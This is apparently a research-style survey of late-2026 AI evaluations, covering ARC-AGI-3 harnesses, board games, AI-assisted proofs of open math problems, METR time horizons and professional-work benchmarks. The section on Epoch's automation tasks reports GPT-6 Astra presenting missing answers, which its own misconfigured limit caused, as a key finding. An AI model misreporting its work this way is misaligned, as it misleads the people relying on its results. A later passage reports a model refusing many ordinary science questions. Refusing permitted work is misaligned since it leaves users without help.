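ARC Prize caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level. A model takes 20 actions on the first level, 40 on the second and 80 on the third, then fails. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is:

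(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 0.1125

The model finished three of the five levels and scored 11%. A model that finished every level of every game but took five times the baseline number of actions would score only 4%. A model with a low score may therefore have finished many levels slowly, although ARC Prize also stops a model that exceeds about five times the baseline on a level.

The baseline for each level excludes people who failed it, so the human standard of 100% doesn't mean that everyone finished every game. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester would score 48%. That estimate appears alongside results on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

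### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

ARC Prize and Faisal report these scores on the semi-private games. The two columns come from harnesses that differ in how much they let the model remember.

| Date (2026) | Model | Common harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
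| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic also improved quickly. Its Opus 5 had scored 30.2% by the time Astra came out, according to an OpenAI comparison table quoted by Vellum.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. Random moves wouldn't produce the 96% result, because every wasted move lowers the score. ARC Prize had also checked that random play would almost never win a level.

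ARC Prize defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on private games that the AI system is seeing for the first time. Astra did this with one harness but not the other.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize's researchers read 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%. They attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI then read the runs of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed much of the confusion in them to the harness.

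OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell Sol could see at most about 42 past frames.

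OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. Both new settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

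On the same games, the harness raised Sol's score about threefold, a very large gain that brought it fairly close to the average tester's estimated 48%. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) reports a gain of about fivefold because it compares 38.3% with 7.8%, a score from the different, semi-private set of games.

ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness so that the benchmark would measure the model and not the engineers' ingenuity. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that a model's score with a harness designed around known games is little evidence of how it would do on new ones.

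That is a good argument against custom harnesses, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no hints about the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report had predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' own products. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and managing a long history.

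Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support OpenAI's explanation. With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, scores were between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. This is what one would expect if much of the extra reasoning went into working out again what the model already knew.

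The Standard harness is reasonable for comparing one company's model with another's but poor for comparing models with people, because ARC Prize's testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The 99.9% figure is better for comparing models with people. Even 62.7% may well be higher than the average first-time player would get, given OpenAI's estimate of 48% on easier games.

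The lower score is still somewhat informative, because much real work depends on written notes. When both models had to rely on notes, Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other harnesses are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema scored about 99% with Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models. When a game's score was below 80%, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or setting and counted the better score.

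These are the public games, where ARC Prize has shown that a program replaying human moves gets 100%. Still, Sol had scored 13.3% on them in July, so the model already had more ability than its official score suggested. Schema added an instruction to form a theory and test it. That is general advice, but ARC-AGI-3 is meant in large part to measure whether a model knows to do this without being told.

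### A board game played up to 30 times

ARC-AGI-3 games are short, whereas Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) tested whether models learn from long experience. Epoch chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, because it is obscure and consists mostly of text on cards. The section Epoch used has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough.

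Models got the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played 10 or 30 times. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes. Their scores stayed roughly flat across playthroughs. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but from the first playthrough. One experienced player had recently completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

The models had most trouble with fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds. They chased objectives recklessly instead of dealing with threats first. They also tried few of the available decks, although the best deck may score twice as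 much as the worst.

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, but it helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide, which recommended a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions, helped more. The small gain from the first guide suggests that the models had trouble following good advice as well as discovering good strategy.

In July, Epoch interpreted all this as evidence that training distributions still limited models considerably. The set-up may also explain part of the result, as with ARC-AGI-3. An outside audit concluded that Epoch's arrangements for notes and memory held the models back. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that changing how much history GPT-5.5 kept before compaction shifted its score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives.

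In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that summarizes that researcher's reports. Earlier models had used the card without finding out what it could do. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player skip much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the test is supposed to measure.

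Epoch accepts that the strategy was legitimate, and the best of its human players had used it too. Discovering that a card is far too strong is a good way to learn a game, but it gives little information about whether the model can learn the rest of the game, so banning the card makes sense for future tests. However, the human scores date from July and August, before the ban, so newer models have to play without a card that people were free to use.

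Epoch reports that, since Astra's release, leading models have averaged above the median person and occasionally matched the best person. Epoch recruited only 15 people for the human group, all from its staff's personal and professional networks, and 13 of them are in the published data.

Epoch AI also measures learning directly, by comparing a model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its best score without practice. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The finding in the July report's title was therefore out of date within about three months. The gains are modest for a game with 21 objectives, but unlike a high score alone, they are evidence that the models learn during play.

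### Slay the Spire

In *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of monsters. The best models now win more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, which puts them well past the beginner's stage. But they still have room to improve, as Epoch's October summary gives a win rate of at most 20% at the hardest setting. The summary doesn't include a comparable human win rate.

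Players have written a great deal about how to win *Slay the Spire*, so its sequel is a better test of unfamiliar rules, though the two games share much. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. One win is weak evidence, but the model can't have read a guide to that day's challenge during training.

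### General adaptation or training on games?

The timing of models' improvement is one reason to suspect that developers trained them specifically for games like these. Models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 when those tests appeared, and improved enormously once developers had time to respond. ARC-AGI-3's public games came out more than five months before Astra. A developer could have modeled thousands of similar games on them, and games that signal when a level is complete are well suited to reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles, so the suspicion is plausible.

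Preparation for ARC-AGI-3 alone can't easily explain the other results. Epoch published its board-game test only two months before Astra's release, which left little time to train for it. Astra also improved sharply both at a card game that takes hours and has a long rulebook and at moving shapes around a coloured grid, two tasks with little in common. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practice would have had to carry over to new mechanics.

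The most plausible explanation is that developers trained their models on a wide range of games and other long tasks, and that the models became able to learn new games well beyond those in training. If so, the models have a real ability to adapt. This is close to the middle view's prediction that models would start far behind people and then improve quickly across similar games. The sceptical prediction that models would need far more attempts than people has failed on ARC-AGI-3, unless practice before a model's release is counted, as it is under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

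It is less certain how far this ability extends beyond games. Even the strangest of these games has a fixed set of moves, immediate feedback and a definite way to win. A model that learns them quickly might still do badly at a task where feedback takes months or nobody agrees on the goal.

Developers could settle much of the question about training by removing games from a model's later training and testing it on ARC-AGI-3. If the score stayed high, the ability must have come from elsewhere. If it fell sharply, they could add back one family of games at a time and measure how much each raised the score. Publishing how many ARC-like games a model had trained on would also help. For o3, OpenAI published only the share of public puzzles used in training.

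Outsiders can choose a set of already released models, then commission new games from designers who don't know what the models find hard. People should play the same games for the first time. If the models matched the people on the first day, training aimed at those particular games couldn't be the reason.

ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports ARC Prize wants to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will come close to this. The first scores of existing models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, will show how they do before anyone can practise on the new format. However, ARC Prize is aiming the test at what it calls the invention gap, tasks that need new ideas and not just known ones. A high first score would therefore be much easier to interpret than a low one, which could mean that the models are bad at unfamiliar tasks in general, or only that the designers correctly picked one of their remaining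 weaknesses.

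## Mathematical problems nobody had solved

No model can have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so such problems help to show whether success on the AIME and FrontierMath carried over to mathematical research. Early in 2026 there was little evidence. When Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt for the hardest problem AI could solve, he said that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a good baseline, though AI had also helped to solve a few open problems. By late November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

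### Epoch's list of open problems

Epoch AI built a benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and expanded it to 50 problems in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three, including Litt, decides whether each one matters enough to include. Even the lowest of the four tiers requires that a problem was posed at least ten years ago and that two independent teams have worked on it. A solution to a top-tier problem would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

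These problems have no answer key, so each comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. This restricts the list to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. For a grid of two rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1) work. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to try.

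By early August, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly the less interesting ones, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally added the Hadamard matrix problem to those solved. An Anthropic researcher credited the solution to three people and Claude.

Later totals depend on how one counts collaborations. Epoch first credited people with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by directing an AI and probably wouldn't have solved without it. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The August figure of three is therefore out of date. The total will probably not reach 50,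 because Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution its verifiers could accept.

OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to the verifiers. This is less worrying than its access to FrontierMath's original answers, because a verifier contains no solution, but OpenAI can still test as many candidate solutions as it likes.

### The proofs of 2026

The most famous results came from outside Epoch's list. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

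The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, proved that it can even without an outside force.

The year's proofs also include one of the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines in which removing a single line never disconnects any points. It states that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a cube, the borders of the six faces form such a collection, since each edge lies on two faces. The borders of the regions do the same in any such network that can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, so the difficulty lay in the networks that can't be drawn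 this way.

Alpöge released the Riemann proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to read all of its about 17 million lines to know that the result is right. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, set out the five final theorems, explained why they mean what they should, and scanned the files for anything that could bring in an unproved assumption. A computer compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and checked the proof again with a second, independently written program, all without errors.

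### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians use to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. They build a polynomial that is zero at every solution with multiplicity m, which means roughly that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so:

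number of solutions × m ≤ d

With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. A higher multiplicity lowers this limit, but multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge writes that finding one corresponds to something like differentiating whole numbers.

Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to the right analogous situation. There he and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating a unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge picks this out from tens of such moments.

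Claude also supplied most of the technical expertise. Alpöge says he has little mastery of the branch of mathematics used in the later steps. For some of those steps, he paraphrases Claude's summary and warns that his paraphrase may make no sense. He released the proof before he fully understood the mathematics around it.

However, he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and few people could have steered the model in the right direction. He also praises an argument in OpenAI's release of 6 October, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. His timeline starts on the same day. The proof therefore drew on his long preparation and OpenAI's published work, as well as Claude's contribution.

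An earlier result needed less guidance. In August, a research version of Claude made progress on the zeta function while responding to a request about the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model offered to write a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

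### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's September proof used forcing, an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Any imagined flow satisfies the equations if one may add whatever outside force is needed. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while the required force stays smooth. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it.

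According to Scientific American, Buckmaster posted the night before OpenAI's announcement that he and Alpöge had found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Specialists regard this result as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

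The answer affects how much credit the agents deserve, because hearing that a method is working tells a team which of many approaches to pursue. But the allegation concerns only the method, so on either account people had invented the approach and the agents had to produce the proof.

The November results came from people and AI working together more openly. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to remove the outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. In a post that month, Terence Tao noted that both proofs have versions a computer can check.

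### Successes and failures

A list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison noted that each cost under $2,000, but that there was "no news" on how many other problems had cost as much without being solved.

OpenAI's release of 6 October included the number of problems its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and published papers on 372 of them. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and prove special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of the problems attempted, which is not a poor rate given that mathematicians had failed to solve any of them. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and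 repaired 14.

OpenAI chose the 4,000 in its release, so the selection could still have flattered the model. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which isn't the same as its difficulty, but a company can't easily skew it in its own favour.

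Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Many people had suspected that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A single object that breaks a rule is enough to disprove a conjecture, and a computer can search for one and check it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a prominent case from July, when Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

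Ordinary research has changed too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that the value of this extra work is hard to measure.

### Known tricks in unexpected places

Sceptics would expect models to solve open problems by combining published methods, and much of the evidence supports that description. Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the models are good at "combining existing things". The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's October papers. The trick replaces a geometric object with one from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+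 solutions* (2026) that it appeared in the solutions to two problems that could hardly be more different.

Sauer nonetheless calls both solutions deeply creative. He begins with a common saying among mathematicians, that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. If Sauer is being creative when he reuses a trick in a distant field, it's hard to see why a model doing the same should count as retrieval.

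The same question arises for the strongest number theory result in the October release, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent to 1/2. For x = 10^24, the error would be about 10^12 instead of about 10^21. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve. According to Leech and colleagues, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

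Another October paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians were stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers inside the fractions. The model's proof avoids defining them, a route that people had not taken. Some of the 372 papers clearly contain new ideas, though Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is generous in finding "clever new ideas" in all of so large a batch.

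The race for complicated elliptic curves is a better example for the sceptics. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. From the solution x = 3, y = 5, a standard construction gives x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and then infinitely many more solutions. One starting solution is enough to generate the rest, so this curve has rank 1. Curves of high rank need many independent starting solutions and are very hard to find. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that people took 18 years to make their last advance, while Claude beat the old record within days by finding curves of rank 30 and 31, as Bischoff describes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*.

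By November the record rank was at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) points out that these searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. They took an existing method further, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

In late November several of the most famous problems were also still open, including P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI has published partial results on Hodge and on Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. Given what happened to the others this year, it would be rash to treat any of these as evidence of a lasting limit.

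### Problems that people can solve and models can't

Because people haven't solved any of the problems on a list of unsolved problems, testing models on them can reveal where models are ahead of people but not where people are ahead of models. To find those cases, researchers need problems that people have solved and models haven't seen.

The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, used ten problems, each contributed by a researcher who had solved it but not published the solution (China Science Daily, 2026). The best system, from ETH Zurich, used a panel of three chatbots to criticise and improve its answers, and got six right. None of the four entrants solved any of the other four. Johannes Schmitt of the Zurich team said that on some of these the models never found a key idea the human solver had used, while on others they went in the right direction but couldn't complete the details.

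Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the four problems were further from the published literature in subject and style of proof, and doubted that they were simply harder. She was also surprised by how badly the answers cited their sources. Several used methods from earlier papers, in places word for word, without mentioning those papers.

The middle view would predict this. But it's Williams' impression of four problems, based on the models available to the public in June. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have improved so much since then that the same test might give quite different results now.

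### Does searching on this scale count?

The Navier–Stokes result took 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century without sleep, which no person could do. A sceptic might say that the result, like Deep Blue's chess, shows what enormous computing power can do but little about the ability people use on a new problem.

Most of the October results don't fit that description. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each published result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. (The 7/8 result didn't come from the standard procedure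 and probably needed far more.)

Mathematicians also try many approaches that fail, and a research community can search in parallel for decades. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, also in Hulick's article, thinks AI is most useful for exploring "a thousand dead ends" to find the occasional connection that people missed. Trying more dead ends than a person would shouldn't count against a model's ability to solve new problems in mathematics. It matters in other fields, because such a long search needs some way to recognise success. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the one correct argument in a thousand. Someone trying a thousand business plans has no comparable check, and would need the judgment to drop most of them early.

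### How far the result carries

These proofs refute the claim that high scores reflect memorized answers. They also show that the models' ability extends well beyond exam questions, since a proof of hundreds of pages has little in common with an AIME answer. The generation of models that solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4 also solved many open problems, so FrontierMath was a reasonable predictor of research ability in mathematics.

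Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because proofs can be checked exactly, the written literature is enormous, and developers train models heavily on it. All three views allow for success there, though the sceptical view covers the best proofs only if "published methods" is defined very broadly. The models do much less well at mathematical work that no proof checker can grade. In August, for example, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had answered an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the paper, which Claude had helped to write, was "so poorly written" that other mathematicians would struggle to use it.

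GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of why a model's success with proofs doesn't show that it will do well on other tasks. It solved a long-standing conjecture, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games in the standard set-up. Even with a better harness, it scored below the estimated human average on the public games. A mathematician who could solve the same conjecture would probably have found the games easy.

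## Professional work that is hard to grade

The scientists who answered GPQA and the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath have jobs that involve deciding which experiment to run, noticing when a result looks wrong and writing up their findings for colleagues. This work has no answer key, so someone who knows the job has to grade it, which is slow and expensive. In most of the few tests of this kind from 2026, models with nearly perfect exam scores still produced work that an employer would send back.

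### Eleven tasks from one office

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks, the Epoch Automation Reports, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The set has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models were each given a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

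Epoch graded the work against rubrics that list the requirements an employee's version would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. OpenAI had launched Astra with a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

A model that scores 65% may have done less than two-thirds of the job. If a rubric has 20 requirements and the model meets 13, those may be the 13 easiest, and someone still has to find and fix the seven faults. Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it.

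In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Human researchers make this kind of mistake too, and Epoch has had to raise a similar limit in its own FrontierMath tests. But Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, when the low limit had caused them.

Fable 5.1 failed a design task because it crammed so much information into its graphic that the point was hard to see, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to work from. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. In general, the models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

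The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested in November, didn't meet the standard for an employee either.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes that verdict look more absolute than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own daily work. If Epoch drops every task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail. A new employee with nobody to ask might also miss some requirements on a first attempt, so 65% measures the distance from finished work, not from what a typical new employee would produce.

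### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. The model then tries each task six times. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark them.

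METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people.

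*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On METR's programming and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

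The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

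*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's method may also understate what models can do, because it leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

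The time a task takes a person is also an inconsistent measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Models therefore needed little improvement to get from two-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, but the current leaders are far beyond that range, so this doesn't explain their recent gains.

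### Why success half the time isn't enough

Most employers need a success rate far above 50%. In early 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours, the best model could reach 80% success only on tasks of about 70 minutes. METR's formula fits both points if k is about 0.6, and the same curve can be extended to higher success rates.

| Required chance of success | Length of task, in human time |
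|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 5 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 99% figure could be badly wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in 50 were impossible, no model could score above 98%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If the 99% horizon started at 20 seconds and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach an hour in a little over two years.

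A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may always succeed on some and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks were in the reliable third could give those to the model immediately. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed third, and someone would still have to identify a successful one.

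Failures also add up when one task depends on another. If a project has ten stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time. At 99% per stage, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

### When people mark the work

Software provides the most direct comparison between automatic scores and expert judgment. SWE-bench uses automatic tests to check whether models have fixed bugs in real programs. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the programs' maintainers, who have to work with the code afterwards, rejected half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke project conventions. On that basis, a model that passes the tests on 80% of tasks would produce an acceptable repair on about 40%. METR also found that models did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead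 of using automatic scoring.

No comparable study seems to exist for biology, chemistry and physics, the subjects of GPQA. Such a study would have a specialist and an automatic marker judge the same piece of a current model's scientific work. The closest evidence is one model's scores on different tests. Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond but passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, which covers a broad range of occupations.

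*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable refused many of the questions behind that GPQA score, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. When refusals were counted as failures, the score was 55.6%. The refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards and aren't evidence that Fable couldn't answer, but a chemist who wanted an assistant would still not have had one.

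A newer test may fill part of the gap in science. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) introduces 206 tasks made with specialist partners in 11 fields, including biology and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although Kan and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. An overall ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could do a particular scientist's work.

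The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work, using real paid freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work and $200. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the one a client paid for, and the main score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

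When the index came out, the best system did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. Stronger supporting software accounted for some of this sixfold rise in the best score. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on more than five projects in six.

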